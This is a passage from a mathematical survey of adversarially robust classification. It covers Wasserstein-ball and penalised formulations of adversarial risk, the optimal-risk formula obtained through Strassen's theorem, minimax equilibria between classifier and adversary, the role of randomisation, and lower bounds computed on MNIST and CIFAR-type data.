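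With the 0-1 loss and γ = 1/ε², the adversary moves an input exactly when it lies closer to the boundary than ε, which is also what a hard budget of ε allows. The values still differ, because the penalised risk is net of the cost. In the Gaussian example γ is 4, the mean squared distance is 0.0136, and the penalised risk is

0.309 − 4 · 0.0136 ≈ 0.254.

The classifier still gets 30.9% of the perturbed inputs wrong. The penalised value is not an error rate, and reporting it as robust error understates how often the classifier is wrong.

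Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, describe when the method of Sinha and his co-authors finds the exact worst case. If the gradient of the loss in x is M-Lipschitz and γ > M/2, the penalised loss is strongly concave in x′, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent reaches it. They object that M is intractable for deep networks and that a γ large enough to ensure strong concavity leaves the adversary almost powerless. A short calculation supports the second point. If the loss itself is K-Lipschitz, a move of length r raises it by at most Kr and incurs a penalty of γr², so no optimal move is longer than K/γ.

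Pinot and colleagues use penalties for a different purpose and keep the hard budget. They subtract λ times a penalty from the adversary's objective. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the adversary moves, and the norm penalty is the mean ℓ2 distance moved.

Under the mass penalty, each new error gains the adversary 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. For λ < 1, the adversary attacks every correctly classified input that it can turn into an error, and no others. The error rate in the Gaussian example is still 0.309, and the net value is 0.159 + (1 − λ)·0.150. Without the hard budget, this penalty would be useless because it does not depend on distance, so the adversary would turn every input into an error.

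The norm penalty limits distance by itself. Attacking an input at distance r increases the net value only if λr < 1, so the maximum attack distance is the smaller of ε and 1/λ. At ε = 0.5, the hard budget binds for every λ below 2. With λ = 1, the net value is 0.309 − 0.040 ≈ 0.269.

Both penalties rule out the attack that shifts each Gaussian by the full 0.5, because that attack moves some inputs without any benefit to the adversary. The optimal attack therefore depends closely on the classifier, and the game studied by Pinot and colleagues no longer has an equilibrium.

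### Attacks that waste distance

Under a penalty on squared distance, a map that sends each label-0 input to its best destination is cyclically monotone, meaning that exchanging destinations among these inputs cannot reduce the total squared distance. An exchange leaves the total loss unchanged, so if it reduced the total squared distance, the original map would not have been optimal. A hard budget does not guarantee this property.

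Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove it for differentiable Lipschitz losses. They also prove that a map falls short of the optimal attack by at least γ times its Monge gap, which is the mean squared distance that a better pairing of the same starting points and destinations would save. The exchange argument also covers the 0-1 loss whenever an optimal map exists.

Training algorithms usually run gradient ascent separately from each example. In one dimension the resulting map is still monotone if the steps are small enough, but in two dimensions it may not be. In an example from the paper, gradient ascent takes (−1,1) to (2.17,1.98) and (1,−1) to (−3.96,−2.00). The squared distances sum to about 36.6. Exchanging the two destinations reduces the sum to 28.0 without changing the total loss.

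The paper offers two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, alternates between taking gradient steps and reassigning each example to the best destination for it found in the batch. The second defines the attack as the gradient of a neural network that is convex in its input, which guarantees that the attack is cyclically monotone. The table shows CIFAR10 results from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, with accuracy measured against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a hard ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

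| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Monge gap | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard budget, as in Mądry and colleagues | 90.05% | 50.26% | 0.00081 | 659 |
| Penalty, separate gradient ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
| Penalty, entropy-based sampling (WFR) | 91.03% | 50.37% | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| Penalty, multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
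| Penalty, convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

The two new methods have the smallest gaps and the highest robust accuracy, as the theory suggests. Among the other methods, a smaller gap doesn't reliably mean higher robust accuracy. The sampling method has seven times the gap of separate gradient ascent but is slightly more accurate under attack. The lower bound only links the gap to the quality of the attack during training, and a small gap doesn't guarantee a strong attack, since leaving every input unchanged gives a gap of zero. According to the paper's text, only hard-budget training was faster than the convex network, but its figures show that separate ascent and multi-start ascent also finished sooner.

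Although the methods train against a penalty, the test used a hard budget. This is a sensible way to compare them with other defences, but the resulting accuracies do not estimate the penalised risk in the theorems.

### One ball per class or one for all examples

The definition of R_p(A) gives each class its own ball. Alternatively, a single Wp ball can surround the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If changing a label has infinite cost, the joint budget requires

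[T·(mean cost for label 0) + (mean cost for label 1)] / (T+1) ≤ εᵖ.

Any attack that satisfies both class budgets also satisfies the joint one, so the joint risk is at least as large. It can be larger because the adversary can use the whole budget on the class that is easier to attack. Suppose all label-0 inputs are at distance 1 from an error and all label-1 inputs at distance 3, with equal priors, p = 1 and ε = 0.5. With separate budgets, the adversary can turn ½ of label 0 and ⅙ of label 1 into errors, for a risk of ⅓. With a joint budget, it can turn all of label 0 into errors and leave label 1 unchanged, for a risk of ½.

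The Gaussian values of 0.597 and 0.741 hold for both versions, because the classes are mirror images and the best joint attack has the same maximum perturbation distance for each. Under a hard budget the two versions always agree, because the budget limits each perturbation separately. They also agree under a penalty, because the total penalty is a sum over examples and there is no shared budget to divide between the classes.

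The adversary can also flip labels if the distance between labelled examples is ‖x′ − x‖₂, plus a finite κ when the labels differ. It can turn a correctly classified example at distance r from the boundary into an error by moving it across the boundary or by flipping its label in place, so the smallest change needed is min(r,κ). In the Gaussian example with a joint W₁ budget of 0.5 and κ = 1, the adversary first moves the correctly classified inputs within 1 of the boundary across it, which raises the error rate to ½ and uses 0.184 of the budget. It spends the remaining 0.316 on flipping labels, which raises the risk to 0.816, compared with 0.741 when labels are fixed. Flipping labels doesn't help the adversary when κ is above 1.645, the farthest the original attack moves any input. As κ falls to 0, the risk rises to 1 for every classifier.

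Allowing label flips is a natural way to model mislabelled training data, but it makes no sense for an attacker who can only alter images.

### From the W∞ ball to adversarial training

All these balls generalise ordinary adversarial training. According to Pydi and Jog, Staib and Jegelka (2017) and Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019) had already linked the worst-case loss inside ε-balls to the worst-case distribution in a W∞ ball. Both of these earlier proofs assumed a measurable worst-case map, and the nearly optimal maps used for general losses make that assumption unnecessary.

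The training formula of Mądry and colleagues is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, with p = ∞ and the training set as its centre. Lowering p keeps the formula's structure but makes the examples share a perturbation budget, so the attack concentrates on examples near the decision boundary.

### A ball around the sample

The balls so far are centred on the true class distributions, which are unknown in practice. Pydi and Jog point out that the DRO literature usually centres the ball on the empirical distribution instead, so the ball has to cover sampling error as well as attacks. If the true distribution is within W_p distance η of the empirical one, then by the triangle inequality the ball of radius ε + η around the empirical distribution contains the ball of radius ε around the true one. The worst-case risk over the larger ball is therefore an upper bound on R_p.

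If the inputs are unbounded, no W∞ ball around a sample contains the true distribution, because some probability always lies further than the ball's radius ε from every sample point. Pydi and Jog credit this observation to Bertsimas and colleagues. For finite p, the Wp distance between the sample and the true distribution tends to 0 as the sample grows, provided the p-th moment is finite.

A sample of one shows both effects. Suppose the only label-0 observation in the Gaussian example is at −1. The worst-case error rate on label 0 over a W∞ ball of radius 0.5 around it is 0, although the true rate is 0.159 even without an adversary. The W₁ distance from the single point to N(−1,1) is 0.798. A W₁ ball of that radius contains the true distribution, and its worst-case error rate is 0.798, a valid bound but about five times the true rate.

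With infinite label cost, every distribution in a joint ball has the same label proportions as the sample. If 48 of 100 sampled examples have label 1 and the true share is one half, the ball can't contain the true distribution at any radius. A finite label cost avoids this.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how well a sample determines the lowest penalised risk. The learner may randomise. The adversary can move inputs but can't change labels, and a cost c(x,x′) penalises each move. Choosing the zero-or-infinite cost used earlier for couplings recovers the hard budget.

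They show that the lowest hard-budget risk can jump when the data barely change. Suppose three equally likely classes are at (0,1), (1,0) and (−1,0), and the adversary can move each by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. It can move all three to the origin, so the lowest risk is ⅔. If the third class starts even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer make it meet either of the others, and the lowest risk drops to ⅓. The lowest risk computed from a sample therefore need not converge to the true lowest risk, even if the sample converges to the true distribution.

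Their remedy is a cost such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p > 1. For two classes, the game then turns into what they call optimal partial transport: the adversary pairs some label-0 mass with an equal amount of label-1 mass and moves each pair to a common point where the learner can't tell the labels apart. With p = 2 and ℓ2 distances, the best meeting point is the midpoint, and a pair at distance D costs D²/(2ε²) in total. If each class sits at a single point and the priors are equal, the lowest risk is

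½·max(0, 1 − D²/(2ε²)),

which changes continuously with D. Under a hard budget it jumps from ½ to 0 as D passes 2ε. The learner needs randomisation to reach this value. At D = √2·ε, a classifier whose probability of answering 1 rises gradually between the two points has a penalised risk of 0, while the best fixed region has 0.414.

Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems for penalties of this kind. For each example, let g be the chance of a correct answer after the best attack, plus the penalty for that attack, when the learner uses its best classifier. If g is unique, the lowest penalised risk computed from n examples is approximately normal around its own mean, with variance Var(g)/n, when n is large. That mean may differ from the true risk, so the theorem alone doesn't give a confidence interval for it. The second theorem removes this bias by adding the same kind of random noise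 to the sample and the true distribution, but it then describes the risk of the noisy data.

For two classes with densities and connected supports, g is provably unique as long as the adversary leaves some mass unpaired. If the adversary pairs all the mass, one can raise g by a constant on one class and lower it by the same constant on the other, so the variance in the theorem has no definite value.

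Their last result bounds the price of training on a sample. The best classifier for the sample has a true penalised risk that exceeds the minimum by at most

2·max(2, L)·W₁(truth, sample),

where W₁ charges 1 for a change of label and L limits how fast g can vary with x. For the cost (distance/ε)ᵖ no worthwhile move is longer than ε, so one can take L = p/ε. The bound therefore gets worse as p grows and the cost approaches a hard budget, which fits the jump in the three-class example.

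For inputs in d ≥ 3 dimensions with a finite third moment, the expected bound shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. This is infeasible for CIFAR images, which have 3,072 coordinates. Kim and Kwon also give a version for bounded data in which the exponent depends on the dimension of the set that the data occupy. Any practical guarantee would require that dimension to be small.

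## Optimal risk and the order of play

The comparisons so far fixed the decision region A and varied the adversary. The optimal adversarial risk R*_ε is the infimum of R_ε(A) over all Borel regions A, so no classifier can have a lower adversarial risk at budget ε. With equal priors, R*_ε depends only on how much probability mass from p₀ and p₁ the adversary can move to the same points within that budget.

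### Pairs that no classifier can separate

Suppose an input x₀ with label 0 and an input x₁ with label 1 are at most 2ε apart. The adversary can move either one to their midpoint. If the midpoint lies in A, the classifier gets x₀ wrong after the move, and otherwise it gets x₁ wrong. So for any choice of A, the adversary can cause an error on at least one of the two inputs.

To apply this to whole distributions, pair the two classes through a coupling of p₀ and p₁. (The couplings in earlier sections paired original inputs with perturbed ones.) Define

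Dε(p₀,p₁) = inf over couplings of P(‖x₀ − x₁‖₂ > 2ε),

the smallest share of pairs that the adversary cannot bring together. Under any coupling, each pair at distance 2ε or less contributes at least one error, so

p₀(A⊕ε) + p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε) ≥ P(‖x₀ − x₁‖₂ ≤ 2ε).

Taking the best coupling and halving both sides gives R_ε(A) ≥ ½(1 − Dε) for every Borel region A.

Strassen's theorem shows that some regions come arbitrarily close to this bound. It states that

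Dε(p₀,p₁) = sup over closed sets B of [p₁(B) − p₀(B⊕2ε)].

The supremum cannot exceed Dε, because each label-1 input in B is paired with a label-0 input that is either in B⊕2ε or more than 2ε away. Equality follows from linear programming duality. If each class consists of n equally weighted points, this equality reduces to a version of Hall's marriage theorem. When as many label-1 points as possible are paired with distinct label-0 points within 2ε, the number left unpaired equals the largest amount by which any set of label-1 points outnumbers the label-0 points within 2ε of it.

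A good region now comes directly from a good set B:

1. Choose a closed B for which p₁(B) − p₀(B⊕2ε) is within δ of Dε, and let A = B⊕ε.
2. Expanding A by ε gives B⊕2ε, so the error rate on label 0 is p₀(B⊕2ε).
3. If a label-1 input lies in B, its whole ε-ball lies in A, so the adversary cannot make it an error. The error rate on label 1 is at most 1 − p₁(B).
4. Averaging the two gives R_ε(A) ≤ ½(1 − Dε + δ).

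Since δ can be as small as we like,

R*_ε = ½(1 − Dε(p₀,p₁)).

At ε = 0, D₀ is the total variation distance and the formula gives the Bayes risk. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues published a version of the formula for measurable regions, and Pydi and Jog used Strassen's theorem to give a shorter proof for closed regions.

Dε is a transport cost but not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. For point masses at 0, 2ε and 4ε, it is 0 between neighbours and 1 between the two ends. Dε is 0 exactly when W∞(p₀,p₁) ≤ 2ε. The optimal risk is then ½, and no classifier does better than one that ignores its input.

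### Gaussian classes

In the Gaussian example, ε = 0.5, so the adversary can move two inputs to the same point if they are at most 1 apart. Shifting p₀ = N(−1,1) to the right by 1 gives N(0,1). The overlap of N(0,1) with p₁ = N(1,1) has mass 2Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.617, so a coupling can pair that much mass from each class at distance exactly 1. Hence Dε ≤ 1 − 0.617 = 0.383.

Strassen's theorem supplies the matching lower bound. For B = [0.5,∞),

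p₁(B) − p₀(B⊕1) = Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.691 − 0.309 ≈ 0.383.

So Dε ≈ 0.383 and R*_ε ≈ ½(1 − 0.383) ≈ 0.309, which is the risk of the region [0,∞). The construction above gives the same region, since B⊕0.5 = [0,∞).

Pydi and Jog prove the general statement for two Gaussians with equal variance. The Bayes-optimal threshold remains optimal as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means (here, ε < 1). For larger ε, its risk exceeds ½ and a constant classifier is better. The same result holds in d dimensions for identity covariances and the ℓ2 norm, with a half-space in place of the half-line. Bhagoji et al. allow any shared covariance matrix and other ℓp norms.

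When the variances are unequal, the best region changes with the budget. Let label 0 follow N(0,1) and label 1 follow N(0,4), which has standard deviation 2. Pydi and Jog show that the best region is {|x| ≥ m}, where m solves p₁(m + ε) = p₀(m − ε). Without an adversary, m ≈ 1.36 and the risk is 0.339. At ε = 0.5, the boundary moves to m ≈ 2.35 and the risk is 0.455. Keeping the old boundary would give a risk of 0.519, worse than guessing. The optimal risk stays below ½ at every budget because the wider class's tails make the W∞ distance between the two classes infinite.

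A cruder bound uses ordinary Wasserstein distances. Markov's inequality gives

R*_ε ≥ ½[1 − (Wₚ(p₀,p₁)/(2ε))ᵖ],

but Pydi and Jog consider such bounds often too loose to use. In the Gaussian example Wₚ = 2 for every p, so the bound is positive only for ε > 1, where the true value has already reached ½.

### Unequal priors

When label 0 is T times as common as label 1, the adversary has more label-0 mass than it can pair. It therefore chooses which part to use. Pydi and Jog extend Strassen's theorem to measures of unequal mass and obtain

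R*_ε = [1 − inf over q of Dε(q,p₁)] / (T+1),

where q ranges over the probability distributions with q(B) ≤ T·p₀(B) for every Borel set B. Each q is a selection of label-0 mass equal in size to the label-1 class.

The two-point example from the start illustrates this at ε = 0. In it, p₀ puts 0.8 on the point 0 and 0.2 on the point 1, while p₁ puts 0.3 on 0 and 0.7 on 1. For T = 2, q can put at most 0.4 on the point 1, so the q closest to p₁ puts 0.6 on 0 and 0.4 on 1. The total variation distance between q and p₁ is then 0.3, and the optimal risk is (1 − 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.233, which A = {1} attains. For T = 4, q can equal p₁, so the distance is 0 and the optimal risk is ⅕, the value found earlier for the classifier that always answers 0.

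### The adversary can move first

The definition of R*_ε gives the adversary the last move: the classifier chooses A, and the adversary then chooses the attack that is worst for A. One can also reverse the order. The adversary first commits to perturbed distributions p₀′ and p₁′ in the W∞ balls of radius ε, and the classifier then chooses the best region for them. If r(A,p₀′,p₁′) is the resulting error rate, then

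sup over p₀′, p₁′ of inf over A of r ≤ inf over A of sup over p₀′, p₁′ of r,

because the player who moves second has more information. A minimax theorem says that the two sides are equal.

The midpoint argument proves that the adversary loses nothing by moving first. Some coupling attains the infimum in Dε, since pairs more than 2ε apart form an open set and the probability of an open set cannot rise in a weak limit. Under this coupling, the adversary moves both members of every pair at most 2ε apart to their midpoint and leaves the other inputs where they are. The two perturbed classes then share a mass of 1 − Dε, on which no classifier can tell them apart. Every region therefore has an error of at least ½(1 − Dε), which is the optimal risk.

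For equal priors, the best error against a committed pair is ½(1 − TV(p₀′,p₁′)). The minimax theorem therefore also gives

Dε(p₀,p₁) = min TV(p₀′,p₁′) over the two W∞ balls.

In the Gaussian example, shifting each class by 0.5 towards the other gives N(−0.5,1) and N(0.5,1), with total variation distance 2Φ(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.383. No other pair in the balls is closer, because the region [0,∞) has error at most 0.309 under any allowed attack. The best error against any such pair is therefore at most 0.309, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.383.

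The worst pair is not unique, because the midpoint attack leaves the unpaired mass in place and produces different distributions with the same distance. But an attack can be the worst for the best region without being a worst pair. The hand-built maps in the section on transport maps raised the error of [0,∞) to 0.309, but a different region had an error of only 0.067 against them. To guarantee an error of 0.309, an adversary who commits first needs an attack against which no region has a lower error.

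### Conditions for the theorem

The argument requires the midpoint property, which means that any two points have a third point exactly halfway between them. Every normed space has this property, but a metric space in which all distinct points are at distance 1 does not. If label 0 is at one point of such a space, label 1 is at another, and ε = ½, the adversary cannot move anything, so the optimal risk is 0. But the points are only 2ε apart, so Dε = 0 and the formula would give ½.

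Pydi and Jog assume the midpoint property in their minimax theorems outside ℝᵈ, but they state the formula for R*_ε for all complete separable metric spaces. The example shows that the formula also requires the midpoint property, or at least some condition that makes two expansions by ε reach as far as one expansion by 2ε. The formula is correct in ℝᵈ.

Published theorems differ in what they guarantee beyond equality of the two values. If a best region and a worst pair both exist, they form a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

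| Theorem | Setting | Best region | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog, via 2-alternating capacities | ℝᵈ, any priors | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Pydi and Jog, via transport | Midpoint property, equal priors | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Pydi and Jog, via transport | Midpoint property, unequal priors | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | ℝᵈ, any priors | Guaranteed, and Borel | Guaranteed |

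The first theorem allows all Lebesgue measurable regions, but their risk may be undefined if the classes lack densities. Frank states the last theorem for Borel regions, which avoids this problem. In the two transport theorems, Pydi and Jog still obtain, for any δ > 0, an approximate equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than δ.

The missing existence guarantees can be proved. With unequal priors, Pydi and Jog's extension of Strassen's theorem provides an optimal coupling, and moving its close pairs of points to measurably chosen midpoints gives a worst pair of distributions. A different argument, which doesn't need midpoints, shows that a best decision region exists.

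### Existence of a best region

An infimum over regions need not be attained, and the usual compactness arguments don't apply directly, because a sequence of regions can oscillate ever faster without settling down. Submodularity provides a way around this. Both terms of R_ε have this property, so

R_ε(A ∪ B) + R_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ R_ε(A) + R_ε(B).

Neither term on the left can be below R*_ε. If A and B exceed the optimum by a and b, their union therefore exceeds it by at most a + b. This leads to a best region in three steps:

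1. Choose Borel regions A₁, A₂, … such that Aₙ exceeds the optimum by at most 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Let Cₙ be the union of Aₙ, Aₙ₊₁ and all later regions. The finite unions exceed the optimum by at most 2¹⁻ⁿ in total. As they grow to Cₙ, the probability of their expansion converges to that of Cₙ⊕ε, and the expansion of the complement can only shrink. So Cₙ also exceeds the optimum by at most 2¹⁻ⁿ.
3. Let A be the intersection of all the Cₙ, which consists of the points that belong to infinitely many Aₙ. Exchanging the roles of A and Aᶜ in step 2 shows that R_ε(A) is at most the limit of R_ε(Cₙ), which is R*_ε.

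The region A is Borel, and the argument works for any class distributions, with or without densities.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri gave the first general existence results in their 2021 paper on the adversarial Bayes classifier, their name for a best region. Their extended version corrects two errors in the conference paper, one in the definition of a robustness property used in the theorems and one about the measurability of expanded sets in general metric spaces. It also covers all norms on ℝᵈ, some of which the original missed. It still contains the measurability error described earlier, which does not affect Borel regions.

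### Uniqueness

An optimal region is almost never unique as a set. In the Gaussian example, [0,∞) and (0,∞) have the same risk. The useful notion is therefore uniqueness up to degeneracy, where two optimal regions count as the same if every region between them is also optimal. According to Frank, this is an equivalence relation when the data have densities.

The Gaussian example shows how uniqueness breaks down as the budget grows. The region [t,∞) has adversarial risk

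½[1 − Φ(t + 1 − ε) + Φ(t − 1 + ε)].

For ε < 1, the risk has its only minimum at t = 0. At ε = 1, the two Φ terms cancel and every threshold has risk ½, as do both constant classifiers. For ε > 1, every threshold has risk above ½, and the constant classifiers remain optimal. The two constant classifiers are not equivalent. A classifier that answers 1 only on a short interval lies between them, and the adversary can make it misclassify every label-1 input and some label-0 inputs.

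In one dimension, calculus narrows down the candidates. If the densities are continuous and a best region switches from answering 0 to answering 1 at an isolated boundary point a, moving a slightly must not change the risk to first order. This requires

p₁(a + ε) = T·p₀(a − ε),

and a switch from 1 to 0 requires the same equation with the signs of ε reversed. The condition compares the densities at the two inputs that can just reach the boundary, instead of at the boundary itself. Frank's *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* develops a procedure that finds all the best regions for a family of one-dimensional distributions, and shows that they become more regular in certain ways as ε grows.

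### An adversary limited to deterministic maps

Against a fixed region, maps, kernels and couplings all give the same risk. When the adversary moves first, they can give different values.

Suppose all label-0 inputs are at 0, half of the label-1 inputs are at −1 and the other half are at 1, the two classes have equal priors, and ε = ½. An adversary who uses couplings can move half of the label-0 mass to −½ and half to ½, and move the label-1 inputs to the same two points. The two classes then have identical distributions, so every classifier has an error of ½.

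A deterministic map has to send all the label-0 mass to one point. Suppose it sends that mass to ½, along with the label-1 inputs from 1. Half of all examples are then at ½ with label 0, and a quarter are there with label 1. The classifier predicts 0 at ½ and 1 everywhere else, so its error is ¼. The adversary can't do better with a deterministic map, because the label-0 mass can meet only one of the two label-1 groups.

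If the classifier moves first, an adversary limited to maps is again as strong as one that can use couplings. If A contains −½ or ½, the adversary moves every label-0 input to that point; otherwise, it moves the label-1 inputs to −½ and ½. The error is at least ½ in either case.

| Adversary | Classifier moves first | Adversary moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Couplings or kernels | ½ | ½ |
| Deterministic maps | ½ | ¼ |

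When the adversary is restricted to maps, the value of the game depends on who plays first, so there is no pure equilibrium. If the adversary can choose with equal probability between the map that sends 0 to −½ and the one that sends it to ½, the value returns to ½, because the mixture acts as a kernel.

The example does not depend on point masses. If we replace each point with a vertical segment of length 1 in the plane, the values remain ½ and ¼. A kernel can still split the label-0 mass at every height and a map cannot, as in the earlier comparison of maps and kernels.

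### Three findings about equilibria

Three papers reach apparently conflicting conclusions about equilibria between classifier and adversary because each analyses a different game. Pinot and colleagues found no pure equilibrium, Meunier and colleagues found a mixed one, in which the players may randomise, and Pydi and Jog found a pure one.

| Work | Adversary | Classifier | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
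| Pinot and colleagues | One map per label; hard budget and a penalty | Signs of continuous functions, no randomising | No pure equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | Couplings; hard budget | Random mixtures from a parametrised family | Mixed equilibrium |
| Pydi and Jog | Pairs in W∞ balls; hard budget | Any region, no randomising | Pure equilibrium |

Pydi and Jog attribute the contrast with Pinot and colleagues to the penalty, and a small example confirms that the penalty alone is enough. Label 0 sits at one point and label 1 at another, 1.5ε away, with equal priors. The adversary's penalty is λ = 0.2 times the share of inputs it moves. If the adversary moves first, it must move both classes to make them meet, which gives an error of 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 and a net value of 0.3. If the classifier moves first, the midpoint belongs either to A or to its complement, so the adversary can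 get one class misclassified by moving only that class to the midpoint. Its net value is then at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and a well-placed boundary keeps it from exceeding 0.4. The second mover therefore has an advantage of 0.1, which disappears when λ = 0.

This example uses only deterministic maps, but allowing couplings would not change its values. Therefore, in the game of Pinot and his co-authors, either the penalty or the restriction to deterministic maps can by itself rule out a pure equilibrium. The penalty does so here, and the restriction does so in the example with values ½ and ¼.

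The mixed equilibrium of Meunier and colleagues has a different cause. The classifier may be restricted to a limited family, such as neural networks with a given architecture, and that family may not include a classifier with the region that a pure equilibrium requires. Randomising over classifiers in the family can partly compensate.

### When randomising helps the classifier

Take label 0 at 0, label 1 at 3, equal priors and ε = ½. Suppose only two regions are available:

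- A₁ = [2,∞) together with the interval [−0.5,−0.4];
- A₂ = [2,∞) together with the interval [0.4,0.5].

Both classify label-1 inputs safely, but each has a harmful interval within reach of 0, so each has an adversarial risk of ½. If the classifier instead chooses between them by tossing a fair coin after the adversary has moved, the risk drops to ¼, because no single position fools both and the adversary succeeds on label-0 inputs only half the time. An adversary who moves first can also guarantee a risk of at least ¼ by sending half of the label-0 inputs in each direction, so ¼ is the value of the mixed game.

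But the fixed region A₁ ∩ A₂ = [2,∞) has risk 0. The coin helped only because that region was missing from the family.

Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that both effects are general. They give conditions under which a random mixture beats every member of a base family, and prove that for any randomised binary classifier some deterministic one does at least as well. For a hard budget, the second result follows from an averaging identity. Let h(x) be the probability that the classifier answers 1 at x, and suppose that the adversary knows h but not the outcome of the coin toss. For a label-0 input, the worst error probability is the supremum of h over the ε-ball, and for every t below this supremum the ball contains a point where h > t. Integrating over t, and treating label 1 in the same way, gives

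risk of h = ∫₀¹ R_ε({h > t}) dt.

A randomised classifier's risk is thus the average of the risks of its threshold regions, so at least one region has a risk no higher than the average. In the example, thresholds below ½ give A₁ ∪ A₂, with risk ½, and the others give A₁ ∩ A₂, with risk 0. These risks average to ¼, which is the mixture's risk.

The identity also explains why Pydi and Jog could find a pure equilibrium even though standard minimax theorems require a convex set and regions do not form one. Randomised classifiers do form a convex set, and allowing them does not lower the optimal risk.

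The conclusion depends on the hard budget and on having two classes. Under the squared-distance penalty in the previous section's two-point example, a randomised classifier had a penalised risk of 0, while the best fixed region had 0.414. With three classes, randomising can help even under a hard budget. Suppose three equally likely classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.9ε. The adversary can move any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but it can't move all three to the same point, since the centre is about 1.10ε from each corner. A fixed classifier gives each midpoint one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two classes that can be moved there. It can therefore protect at most one class, and its risk is at least ⅔. A randomised classifier can choose each of the two possible labels with probability ½ at every midpoint. If it is also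 correct with probability at least ½ everywhere else within the adversary's reach, its risk is ½.

### Lower bounds on image data

The formula for R*_ε becomes a finite calculation when each class is a set of n images. Join two images by an edge if they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart, and let M be the largest number of edges that share no image. An optimal coupling pairs off exactly these M close pairs, so Dε = 1 − M/n and

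R*_ε = M/(2n).

For example, let the label-0 inputs be 0, 1 and 5, let the label-1 inputs be 0.8, 1.2 and 9, and let ε = 0.5. Then 0 can pair with 0.8, and 1 with 1.2, but 5 and 9 have no partner, so M = 2. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial error of at least ⅓ on these six inputs. Standard matching algorithms find M without training a classifier. If two images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so does their midpoint, so restricting the adversary to valid images does not weaken the bound.

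In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues used their transport bound to measure how far robustly trained networks were from the best possible performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Pydi and Jog calculated optimal risks for the same three datasets and SVHN, and for augmented versions of the data. These risks were non-zero, so no classifier could be completely accurate at the perturbation budgets they used, even on the training images.

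A bound of zero is much less informative. The bound stays at zero until 2ε reaches the smallest distance between two images with different labels. For the typical CIFAR ℓ2 budgets of 0.4 to 0.8, a positive bound would require two such images within 0.8 to 1.6 of each other. On average, a sample also understates the optimal risk of the distribution behind it, because the best region for the sample can fit its chance features. In the Gaussian example at ε = 0, sampled points almost never coincide, so the sample's optimal risk is 0, although the true Bayes risk is 0.159.

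### More classes and other losses

Matching covers two classes and the 0-1 loss, but image datasets usually have more classes, and networks are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, −ln v, where v is the probability given to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the bounds to this setting. Earlier multiclass work covered only the 0-1 loss.

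For a hard budget, their calculation assigns each example a number ψ between 0 and 1, the probability of a correct answer that the classifier can guarantee under attack. Whenever the adversary can move several examples with different labels to a common point, their values must satisfy

sum of the ψ values ≤ 1,

because the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1. Subject to these constraints, one minimises the mean of 1 − ψ for the 0-1 loss or of −ln ψ for the cross-entropy. For a finite sample this is a convex problem with one unknown per example. With two classes and the 0-1 loss, its value is again ½(1 − Dε).

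In the triangle example, when only pairs of classes can meet, the best choice is ψ = ½ for every class, which gives a 0-1 risk of ½ and a cross-entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the triangle's side shrinks to √3·ε or less, all three classes can meet at the centre. The best choice is then ψ = ⅓, and the 0-1 risk rises to ⅔ and the cross-entropy to ln 3 ≈ 1.099.

The cross-entropy is never smaller than the 0-1 loss 1 − v, so a bound for the 0-1 loss is also valid for the cross-entropy, only weaker. García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses between the two,

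(1 − v^(1−α))/(1 − α),

which equals the 0-1 loss at α = 0 and approaches the cross-entropy as α tends to 1. The losses increase with α, so each one gives a valid lower bound for those above it.

The first test of the method used 60 points in the plane, 20 from each of three Gaussians with identity covariance and means (−2,2), (2,2) and (−2,−2). Under ℓ2 perturbations, the optimal risk rose with the adversary's budget until the best classifier gave each label probability ⅓. The best classifiers for the 0-1 loss and the cross-entropy loss differed noticeably only near the boundaries between the groups.

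Their second test used 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and for α = 0, 0.75 and 1. To save computation, they enforced the constraints only for groups of at most two or at most three classes. Dropping constraints can only lower the minimum, so the results are valid lower bounds. The choice between two and three made little difference at small budgets, but it must matter at large ones. Setting ψ = ½ everywhere satisfies every two-class constraint, so the two-class bound cannot exceed the first row of the table at any budget.

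| Largest group considered | 0-1 loss | α = 0.75 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.693 |
| Three classes | 0.667 | 0.961 | 1.099 |
| All four classes | 0.750 | 1.172 | 1.386 |

The last row gives the risk under complete confusion, when the adversary can move all four digits to the same point.

The bounds rose in steps under the ℓ∞ budget because the distances between images cluster around certain values. For the cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ budgets, the solver did not converge within its iteration limit. The calculation for α = 0.75 serves as a substitute in those cases, since it gives a valid bound for the cross-entropy that is at least as high as the one from the 0-1 loss.
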